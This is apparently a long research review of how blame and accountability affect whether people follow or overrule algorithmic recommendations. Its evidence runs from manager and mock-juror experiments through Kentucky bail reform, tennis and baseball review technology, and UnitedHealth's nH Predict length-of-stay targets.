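This kind of accountability can lead people to reject advice they think is probably right. Suppose an engineer believes the tool's fix has a 90% chance of working and a manual fix has an 80% chance. If the engineer gets one unit of trouble when a manual fix fails and three when the tool's fix fails, the expected trouble is 0.2 units for the manual fix and 0.3 for the tool's, so the engineer chooses the manual fix.

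The interviews can't establish that accountability caused the rejections, because the company did not vary it. Experienced staff also trusted their own understanding more than the tool, and Allen and Choudhury could not tell whether staff doubted its choice of fix or its ability to carry the fix out. Weitzner's explanation fits this company poorly, because staff described the tool as a welcome relief from dull work and did not think it threatened their jobs.

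### Sparing an employee

People sometimes overrule a recommendation they believe is right because it would be awkward to deliver. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated an imaginary employee. An algorithm turned customer feedback into a recommended rating, which the managers could use or set aside in favour of their own judgement. About 60% used the recommended rating when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low.

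Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about harming their relationship with the employee. An employer who looked only at how often managers followed recommendations overall would miss this pattern and might think the resulting ratings were objective.

Managers were no more willing to use a low rating when they could adjust the final score, but use rose to 63% when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the feedback. The researchers attribute this increase to a better sense of how the algorithm worked. That complicates the explanation based on relationships, since a manager who feared only a quarrel would presumably still fear it after changing the weights. Some managers may have doubted the low score, and others may have wanted reasons they could give to the employee. The wish to avoid a low rating could well be stronger with a real colleague.

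### Which way the pressure runs

Some of the conditions that push people towards overruling or conforming are visible from outside:

| What to look at | Favours overruling | Favours conformity |
|---|---|---|
| **What evaluators see** | How often the worker agrees with the machine | Mainly the overrides that failed |
| **Whether results come to light** | They do, whichever option the worker chose | Only when the worker took the risky option |
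| **What the worker must prove** | That they add something to the machine | That they made no avoidable mistake |
| **Who answers for bad advice** | The person who accepted it | The supplier, or whoever approved the software |
| **Who suffers from the recommendation** | Someone the decision-maker works with | A stranger |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Almog randomly varied whether evaluators could see agreement with the machine, but the effect of failed overrides comes from models such as McLaughlin and Spiess's. The row on who answers for bad advice relies on interviews at one company, and the last row relies on managers' ratings of an imaginary employee.

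A newly hired analyst whose forecasts appear beside the software's has good reason to disagree with it occasionally. A bail judge has more reason to follow a recommendation to detain, because nobody can identify which detentions were needless. A hospital doctor may face both pressures if colleagues think less of doctors who rely on AI and a failed override would lead to an inquiry.

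## Do managers and juries penalise people who overrule the machine?

Studying the people who hand out penalties can show whether a doctor is right to expect an inquiry after a failed override. Researchers have asked volunteers to play a manager setting a bonus, a juror in a malpractice case or a citizen reading about a judge's mistake. Those playing managers penalised overrides, those playing jurors penalised some of them, and those playing citizens hardly cared whether the judge had followed the algorithm.

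### Managers who set the bonus

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, researchers at two German business schools, ran a laboratory experiment in which a decision-maker received an algorithm's recommendation and either followed it or relied on their own judgement. A manager then decided the decision-maker's bonus. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, some managers saw all the recommendations, some saw one and some saw none. Managers who can't see the recommendation can't tell whether it was overruled, so comparing these groups should separate a penalty for overruling from a penalty for bad results.

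Kremer described what appears to be the same experiment in a Cambridge Judge Business School seminar summary, *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024). Managers blamed decision-makers for overruling the algorithm, although they knew that these overrides tended to serve their own interests. Decision-makers then used too little of what they knew. Kremer started from anecdotal evidence of managers who press staff to follow the software but reserve the right to blame them if the decision turns out badly.

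Accounts of the experiment differ on which overrides managers punished. According to the press release, workers lost money even when an override led to a better outcome. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* repeats this, but it isn't independent confirmation, because its author, Peter Remon, is also the press contact. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post that quotes the researchers at length, reports that penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly.

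The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a manager pays these bonuses, which are invented for illustration:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the recommendation** | £10 | £6 |
| **Overruled the recommendation** | £10 | £2 |

A worker choosing between two diagnoses is 60% sure, after looking at the case, that the algorithm has picked the wrong one. Overruling it is better for the manager, but the worker would earn £6.80 on average by overruling and £7.60 by following. The worker would earn more by overruling only if they were more than two-thirds sure. The manager therefore punishes good decisions, despite never docking pay for a successful override.

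Kremer's summary fits this pattern. An override that "tends" to serve the manager is a good decision before anyone knows the result, and someone writing a press release can easily change "a better decision" to "a better outcome". Most likely, overruling cost workers money on average even when it was the right choice, and cost them most when it failed. Managers may also have cut the pay of people whose overrides succeeded, but only the press release and its retelling support this. Neither the press release nor the seminar summary gives the number of participants, the sums at stake or the size of the cuts, so they are evidence that the penalty exists but not of how large it is.

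The researchers, quoted in the blog post, recommend that firms train managers to understand the limits of AI and the value of human judgement. If managers in the experiment already knew that overrides tended to help them, ignorance can't be the whole problem, and such training may do less than changing how firms set bonuses.

How much a firm loses by discouraging overrides also depends on its software. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020) paid participants to evaluate loan applications with an AI's help, using a large set of historical data. People working with the AI could do better than either people or the AI alone, but only under the right conditions. If the AI wasn't accurate enough, people did better without it. Profits rose most when an accurate AI was combined with well-designed organisational practices, which suggests that a firm can waste much of the value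 of good software by managing its users badly. This result concerns the firm's profits, not how managers treat an individual who disagrees with the AI.

### Judging a decision by its result

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in a classic 1988 study. In one case, participants read about a surgeon who decided to perform a risky operation. All of them saw the same facts about the patient and the same odds of death, but some learned that the operation had succeeded and others that the patient had died. They rated the surgeon's thinking as worse when the patient died, although they knew everything the surgeon had known. Participants who were asked said they shouldn't consider the outcome, but it still affected their ratings.

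An employer who pays attention to results isn't always biased, however. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all the relevant information, so they could learn nothing more about the surgeon's reasoning from the patient's death. A manager rarely knows everything the employee knew, so the result is some evidence of the employee's judgement. Suppose half the staff are good at overruling the software and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. After one failed override, the chance that the employee belongs to the better half drops from 50% to 25%. The manager is right to have doubts, but a manager who concluded that the employee had poor judgement would be wrong one time in four. In *Outcome bias in managerial decisions*, a study of football managers who lost their jobs mid-season, Van Ours (2026) describes the error as treating results that are partly luck as if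 they were all skill.

Outcome bias may fall harder on overrides because everyone can see from the recommendation what the person could have done instead. If a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a crime, critics can point to the recommendation to detain. If the tool had advised release, critics would have to make the case for detention themselves. Baron and Hershey found something similar with monetary gambles, where participants thought less of a choice if the rejected option would have turned out well.

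An override can also look like a breach of the rules. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked people to judge humans and machines in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally. Where a workplace treats following the recommendation as normal procedure, a person who overrules it may therefore be at a disadvantage before anything goes wrong.

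There is little direct evidence that people are judged more harshly for overruling an algorithm. In *Ain't blaming you*, an experiment by Ismagilova, one participant made a risky investment for another, either unaided or by handing the choice to an algorithm. The client then rewarded or penalised the investor, either before or after learning the result. Knowing the result strongly influenced the client's judgement, whether the investor or the algorithm had made the choice. But no investor in this experiment rejected a recommendation, and one who decides unaided may be easier to forgive than one who ignores advice.

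### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Malpractice cases raise the stakes, and American jurors often decide whether a doctor's care was reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how they might treat AI advice by giving 2,000 American adults a short story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard care or something non-standard, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. That makes four versions:

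| The AI recommended | The doctor | Care the patient received | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard care** | Accepted | Standard | Most favourably |
| **Standard care** | Rejected | Non-standard | Least favourably |
| **Non-standard care** | Accepted | Non-standard | In between |
| **Non-standard care** | Rejected | Standard | In between |

Participants considered both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no comparable protection. This is troubling for cautious doctors because standard care is the usual defence in a malpractice suit, and the AI's contrary advice weakened that defence.

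In a radiology experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), participants judged a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one story and lung cancer in another. The radiologist had either used no AI or used one that examined the same scan and either found the abnormality or missed it too. Participants were most likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had also missed it, they sided with the patient about as often as when the radiologist had used no AI.

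Tobia and co-authors found that following the machine gives a doctor some protection, at least for standard care, while Bernstein and colleagues found that it gives little. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what each compared. Tobia and co-authors compared doctors who accepted an AI's advice with doctors who rejected it, while Bernstein and colleagues also included a radiologist who had no AI. If agreeing with the AI leaves a doctor no better off than having none, and contradicting it leaves them worse off, then agreeing will look protective compared with contradicting the AI but not compared with having none. A hospital that buys such software may therefore put its doctors at more risk when they overrule it, without protecting them any better when they follow it.

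The medical facts also differ. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has missed something that was on the scan, and the AI's detection proves it could be found, whereas a doctor who chooses an unsuccessful treatment may have made a sensible choice. Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling jurors the AI's error rate could help the radiologist's defence, which makes sense because ignoring a warning is less damning when the software often raises false alarms.

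Participants in both experiments read brief stories and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect. All the patients in the stories were also harmed. Courts can only punish failed overrides, because a doctor whose override saves a patient doesn't get sued for it.

### A judge who frees a drunk driver

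Legal scholars have long assumed that the public would treat judges in the same way, blaming them less for a mistake if they had followed an algorithm and more if they had overruled it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this on American samples. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge either decides alone or first receives advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, recommending either probation or prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

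The main analysis covered 2,765 people. Respondents blamed a judge who had received the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale if the judge had followed the advice and about 6% if the judge had overruled it. The difference between following and overruling was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from software and advice from a probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. The judge's choice had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge.

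Even these increases may be too small to matter. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 new respondents, both effects were in the same direction but smaller, and neither was statistically significant. The more reliable finding is that the predicted pattern did not appear, since no sample showed that following the algorithm protected the judge.

Blame also varied with respondents' trust in experts. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than people with the least. When the judge followed it, they assigned about 17% less. So following the algorithm can protect a judge from blame by some of the public, but not all of it. The researchers also found signs that when a judge agreed with the algorithm, people blamed the judge for handing over a decision that was the judge's to make. One respondent wrote of judges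 that "they hold the office". In the researchers' statistical analysis, this explanation accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of agreement on blame, though they warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

Kremer's managers may have behaved differently because they had a financial interest in the decision and a bonus to withhold, whereas the survey respondents had neither. People may also see independent judgement as a judge's duty but agreeing with the company's software as part of an employee's job. No experiment has directly compared the two roles, so this remains a guess.

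People seem to expect less independence from a judge when nothing has gone wrong. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared overall if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. A court could therefore satisfy the public with a judge who barely looks at the file, until a bad release leads people to question the judge's role.

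### Taking the blame for the machine

That judge may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public discussion centred more on the pilots' errors than on a system that had given them little practice for such a situation.

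Experiments suggest that people do hold a human more responsible for working with a machine than for working with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked participants to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications. The story gave no indication of which member was at fault. Participants then rated the responsibility of one human member, either themselves or somebody else, from 0 to 100:

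| Who was responsible, and for what | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| **Yourself, for discrimination (first study)** | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| **Another person, for a serious lending failure** | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| **Another person, for a filing error** | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| **Yourself, for irresponsible lending** | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| **Another person, for discrimination** | 64.1 | 55.1 |
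| **Yourself, for discrimination (last study)** | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate every time. Even participants who were judging themselves accepted more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy, because participants saw the AI as a constrained tool that carries out instructions and the human as free to question it. The results were consistent across four studies and 1,801 people, but the researchers did not preregister their plans and used the same banking setting throughout.

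In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager who copies a colleague can hope that others will blame a joint failure on bad luck. Copying an AI would offer less protection, since people leave more of the responsibility with the human. That doesn't mean overruling the AI would be any safer, because the participants did not know whether the human had agreed with it.

The human's formal role also seems to matter. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, found that people put less fault on a human who monitored an AI than on one who decided alone or received its recommendations. This is reassuring for monitors, who would have the most to worry about if Elish's argument is right. But most people in this field, such as bail judges and claims reviewers, receive a recommendation and then decide themselves.

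Researchers have not settled whether blaming the machine reduces the blame on the human. In the last of their three studies, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Ozer's respondents blamed the algorithm but did not blame the judge any less. The two results could both hold if people divide blame between parties who act side by side, but hold a judge fully responsible for a decision that only the judge could make.

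### When an employee says the AI did it

Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources worldwide. In the survey, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding its output. These are impressions, and the survey did not check how often employers had disciplined anyone.

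Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, told the magazine that employers should not confuse being blamed with being unfairly disciplined. Lapointe advises treating AI like any other work tool. An employer should first approve particular tools, train people to use them and require a human to review the output. If an employee then copies a fabricated answer into a message to a client without reading it critically, discipline is appropriate. The case is different if an employee followed the policy, exercised judgement and double-checked the information but still made a mistake. Lapointe also recommends investigating each case rather than setting fixed penalties for particular errors.

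This is close to how the neutral employer would treat someone who followed a bad recommendation. It rests on process accountability, which means people answer for how they reached a decision, whatever the result. Lapointe's examples all concern employees who accepted the AI's output, but the same questions apply to an employee who overruled it: whether they knew the policy, looked at the evidence and had a reason to disagree.

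The IBM survey is weak evidence that the rules themselves affect whether people speak up. Where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with humans, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI recommendations, compared with 43% where human resources had only an advisory role. But firms that give human resources this responsibility may differ in many other ways, including how they treated dissent before they bought any AI.

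## Do decisions change when following the recommendation protects the decision-maker?

Ozer and colleagues found no sign that the public is more lenient towards a judge who followed an algorithm, but judges may expect leniency and decide accordingly. Albright looked for evidence of this in Kentucky, where legislators added a recommendation to the risk score judges already had.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

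Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case. The judge sets bail in a few minutes, and can either require the defendant to post money before leaving jail or set what Albright calls "lenient bail", which requires no money. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored every defendant with the same twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and an earlier felony conviction added one. The officer told the judge only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

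In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Legislators recommended lenient bail in far more cases than judges had been setting it. About 90% of cases had the low or moderate scores that the recommendation covered, but judges had set lenient bail in only about a third. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

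Because judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, Albright could test two explanations of how recommendations affect bail decisions. If they only inform judges about risk, this recommendation should not have changed decisions. If they reduce the consequences a judge faces for a failed release, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for the rest.

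### Two comparisons

Albright first compared how bail decisions changed over time for the two groups. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants. That difference is about half of the low- and moderate-risk group's starting rate of 31%. Albright used the high-risk group to estimate the effect of other changes in Kentucky's courts, such as a general drift towards leniency. The same law also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases stable.

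The second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is about as risky as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to set lenient bail for defendants just below the cut-off. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because the officer also describes a 13 as "moderate" and a 14 as "high", and defendants who score 14 are more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges set lenient bail for 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

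### Judges who had ignored the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change may therefore have come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimated how many such judges there were from the lower cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same.

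| Gap in lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores of 5 and 6 (the label changes)** | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| **Scores of 13 and 14 (the label changes, and after the law the recommendation does too)** | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If all judges who hear the label respond to it the same way, the first row implies that they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The remaining 20% of cases could account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points in the second row. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases.

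The bottom of that range depends heavily on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

Albright's other check, which doesn't rely on the 80% figure, covers people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

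These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper. The March 2024 draft reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, but in the 2025 version the uncorrected increase is about 40% at the cut-off and 50% across all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Correcting for judges who had ignored the scores therefore made less difference than a drop from 50% to 30–40% suggests.

### Did judges gain cover?

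The study is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions when the risk score stays the same. It is much weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendation to protect themselves, because Albright did not measure whether Kentucky judges faced less blame when a recommended release went wrong, such as fewer complaints, less hostile press coverage or safer re-elections.

Albright instead offers anecdotes from elsewhere, none of which shows that following lenient advice reduces blame. Judges in New York told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail, against his risk assessment, committed a lethal crime. A school therapist wondered how anyone could let a person go after software had rated them high risk. The New York judges were describing a legal requirement,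 and the other two cases concern people who ignore a warning.

Albright's wording has become more cautious. The 2024 draft credited "reputational cover" and the 2025 version credited reduced liability. The latest abstract refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which allows for other explanations.

Judges may have thought they should respect what elected legislators wanted. Having to give a reason for demanding money may also have deterred a few, although giving a two-word reason takes little effort. The recommendation may also have changed how judges estimated risk. A "moderate" rating ranks a defendant against others without giving the probability that they will miss court, so a judge who learned that the state considered moderate risk safe enough for release might have lowered their own estimate. This explanation works less well for defendants with no risk factors, whom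 judges already knew to be safe.

The rate of lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every risk score from 0 to 13. Protection from blame should matter more to judges when they release riskier defendants, because they are more likely to need it, so this fairly even rise looks at least as much like deference to the law as a response to that protection. But protection could still have played a part, since judges may have been undecided in more cases at some scores than at others.

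Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated what sentencing guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges imposed, which shows that a recommendation has influence even when the facts of the case don't support it. The study doesn't show whether judges follow recommendations out of trust, duty or self-protection.

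A more direct test would check whether the recommendation had a larger effect on judges with more to fear, such as those local newspapers had recently criticised for releasing someone.

### An effect that faded

Before Albright, Megan Stevenson studied the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the number of people released rose only slightly.

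The two studies are compatible. Albright measured the terms of bail, which can change without changing who is released, because some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway. Albright's main estimates also average over the two years after the law, so they can be large even if the effect was shrinking.

The fading effect makes it less likely that the law permanently moved blame from judges to legislators, because judges would then have had a continuing reason to follow it. They may have found that people still blamed them for failed releases, or they may have stopped paying attention to the new law. Either way, an employer who measures adherence only in the first few months after introducing software could badly misjudge its long-term effect.

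David Hausman's 2024 study examines the opposite change, in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed recommendations to release people from immigration detention. According to Albright, releases then fell by 50%. The fall is consistent with officers releasing fewer people once a recommendation no longer protected them from blame. But ICE changed its algorithm's predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two effects.

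Even without that problem, the result would be hard to attribute to officers losing protection from blame. Unlike Kentucky's judges, who do not work for the legislature, ICE officers work for the agency that removed the recommendation, and they might reasonably have taken the removal as a sign that their superiors wanted fewer releases.

### Tennis umpires under review

Tennis umpires' mistakes can be identified, unlike a judge's mistaken detentions, because cameras can establish where the ball landed. Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system with an average error of 3.6 mm, in 2006. Players could challenge an umpire's call, and a large screen then showed the whole stadium whether the umpire had been right. Umpires see no recommendation before they decide, so they can't use one to protect themselves from blame, but they know that the machine may publicly overrule them.

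In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording the ball in the earlier matches, so the researchers could judge umpires in both periods by the same standard. Umpires have hardly any information about where a ball landed that Hawk-Eye lacks, so when they disagree with it, they are almost always wrong.

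Once their calls could be reviewed, umpires became more likely to call close balls in. Before review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed out by less than 20 mm. Under review, that error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed in by the same margin, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The fall is not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes is.

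The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than a wrong "in" call once Hawk-Eye exposes it. Correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire must decide whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or replay it, which can lead to another argument.

Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, players overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires therefore shifted towards the error that was more likely to be exposed, which a simple wish to avoid being caught would not explain. They apparently did so because it was less unpleasant to be exposed for a wrong "in" call.

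The umpires changed their calls without facing any formal penalty. For the first couple of years, tennis authorities did not use Hawk-Eye results to evaluate umpires, and a senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. An organisation that publicly corrects its staff may therefore influence how they decide, even if it doesn't change their pay.

Behaviour within matches supports this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "out" call, umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" than after it upheld an "out" call. Reversals of "in" calls had the opposite effect, of 6.7 percentage points, though this estimate is less certain.

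The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because nearly all the matches without review came before those with it. When Almog and colleagues included only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the contrast between the two errors fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Review did not make umpires careless. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that they made fewer mistakes overall. In the November 2026 version, the error rate within 100 mm of the line is 1.1 points lower, which could be chance. The raw figures for those calls show how the mix of errors changed:

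| Errors per 100 calls | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball was out, umpire called "in"** | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| **Ball was in, umpire called "out"** | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Tennis ended up with fewer errors of both kinds, but an organisation that cares much more about one kind can gain less from review than it expects. Almog and colleagues calculate that a buyer who assumed umpires would not change their behaviour would overestimate the system's value if an uncorrected "in" error did more than about four times the harm of an uncorrected "out" error.

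### Baseball's first challenge season

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge that call, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how the league developed the system, reports that 47% of fans preferred challenges and 23% wanted the cameras to make every call.

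The corrections can be humiliating for umpires. Front Office Sports (2026) describes an early-season game in which the system reversed six calls by the umpire Bucknor, including two in a row that would have put the same batter out. "Everybody sees it," said Alex Cora, who managed one of the teams.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed more than 4 million calls from 2015 to 24 August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in the 2026 season up to that date, and 54% of them succeeded. The researchers measured every season against the same fixed zone and looked at pitches within three inches of its edge. Results for three types of pitch show the pattern:

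| Type of pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 | The same, 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four-seam fastball** | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| **Curveball** | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| **Changeup** | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Umpires called far fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, but they were no better at recognising pitches inside it and became worse with changeups. Lee and colleagues separate where an umpire sets the edge of the strike zone from how consistently the umpire applies it. Consistency had been improving for years and kept to that trend in 2026. The edge moved inwards by more than the trend predicted, so the new system mainly coincided with umpires calling a smaller zone.

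Fear of public reversal is only one possible cause. The league also adopted a new definition of the strike zone in 2026, based on each batter's height, and umpires may simply have been learning it. The challenge system applied to all umpires at once, so there was no comparison group. Almog and colleagues mention another 2026 study by Michopoulos and co-authors, which found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold within a single game. That points more clearly to the challenges, since the definition of the zone doesn't change during a game.

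Individual corrections also had a brief effect. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Changing a strike to a ball seemed to shrink the zone, though this could be chance. Lee and colleagues could detect neither effect by the start of the umpire's next game.

Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for star batters than for others, which made the stars harder to get out. That gap narrowed in 2026, but umpires still called a larger zone when a batter had three balls and no strikes, one ball short of a walk to first base, and a smaller zone when he had two strikes and no balls.

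Baseball used cameras to monitor umpires before players could challenge their calls. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which Bradbury found some evidence that monitoring with QuesTec, an earlier pitch-tracking system, reduced shirking. Bradbury also stressed that umpires were responding to instructions from the league. Such monitoring gives an employer a record of every call, while challenges correct only calls that players dispute, and in 2026 players left many wrong calls unchallenged.

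## How do employers and courts enforce agreement with the machine, and what limits does the law set?

Tennis umpires changed their calls even though nobody disciplined them. Other organisations put more pressure on staff by setting a numerical target, demanding an explanation for every override, or just letting staff know that managers count them.

### A target of 1%

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. (Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.) NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. A case manager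 enters the patient's details and gathers the medical records. The case manager then either asks for more care or recommends that payment stop, and a NaviHealth physician decides.

Managers turned the software's prediction into something much closer to a recommendation. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents showing how, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their 2023 articles. In 2022 the company wanted case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the software projected, and for 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

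The target applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, so a case manager could keep one patient longer if others left early. One told STAT of having 27 patients. If the software had given each of them 17 days, the 1% target would have allowed fewer than five extra days in total, less than a single one-week extension. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14.

The change may have been milder than it appears from these figures. The 2023 document counted "short stays", such as those of patients who quickly return to hospital, which lower the total. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If the earlier target left them out, case managers gained some leeway as the percentage fell.

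The target penalised extra days whether or not the patient needed them. A patient who went home too early counted as a success, unless the patient appealed. Appeals usually added several days to a stay, and former case managers said supervisors then asked what had gone wrong. So a case manager could also get into trouble for agreeing with the software if the patient appealed.

The evidence that NaviHealth disciplined people is weaker than the evidence for the target. The documents show that the target existed and that managers tracked it month by month. The claim that people could lose their jobs for missing it comes from former case managers, and STAT interviewed three for that article, two of them anonymously. The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. But she had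 also missed paperwork deadlines, and the company had first put her on a performance plan, so her case doesn't show what would have happened to someone who missed only the target. Other former employees described a milder response, in which managers asked whether people who repeatedly departed from the algorithm needed retraining.

UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that the company didn't judge employees on it alone, and that it didn't apply to any individual patient's care. When case managers missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

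That last part of the defence is a substantial concession. If supervisors look closely only when stays run long, they will find unjustified extensions and miss unjustified denials. A case manager who expects this has a reason to go along with the software, even if every inquiry is fair and nobody loses a job.

### What the lawsuit can settle

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the software's projections, even if a patient needs more care. The allegation goes further than STAT's reporting, which described a risk of discipline, and the complaint adds no independent evidence for it. The complaint makes the allegation twice, once citing STAT and once "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but can't yet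 prove. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies it both times.

In an October 2025 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) said it had reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers and documented ways in which workers "may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations". All three companies denied that AI made final decisions.

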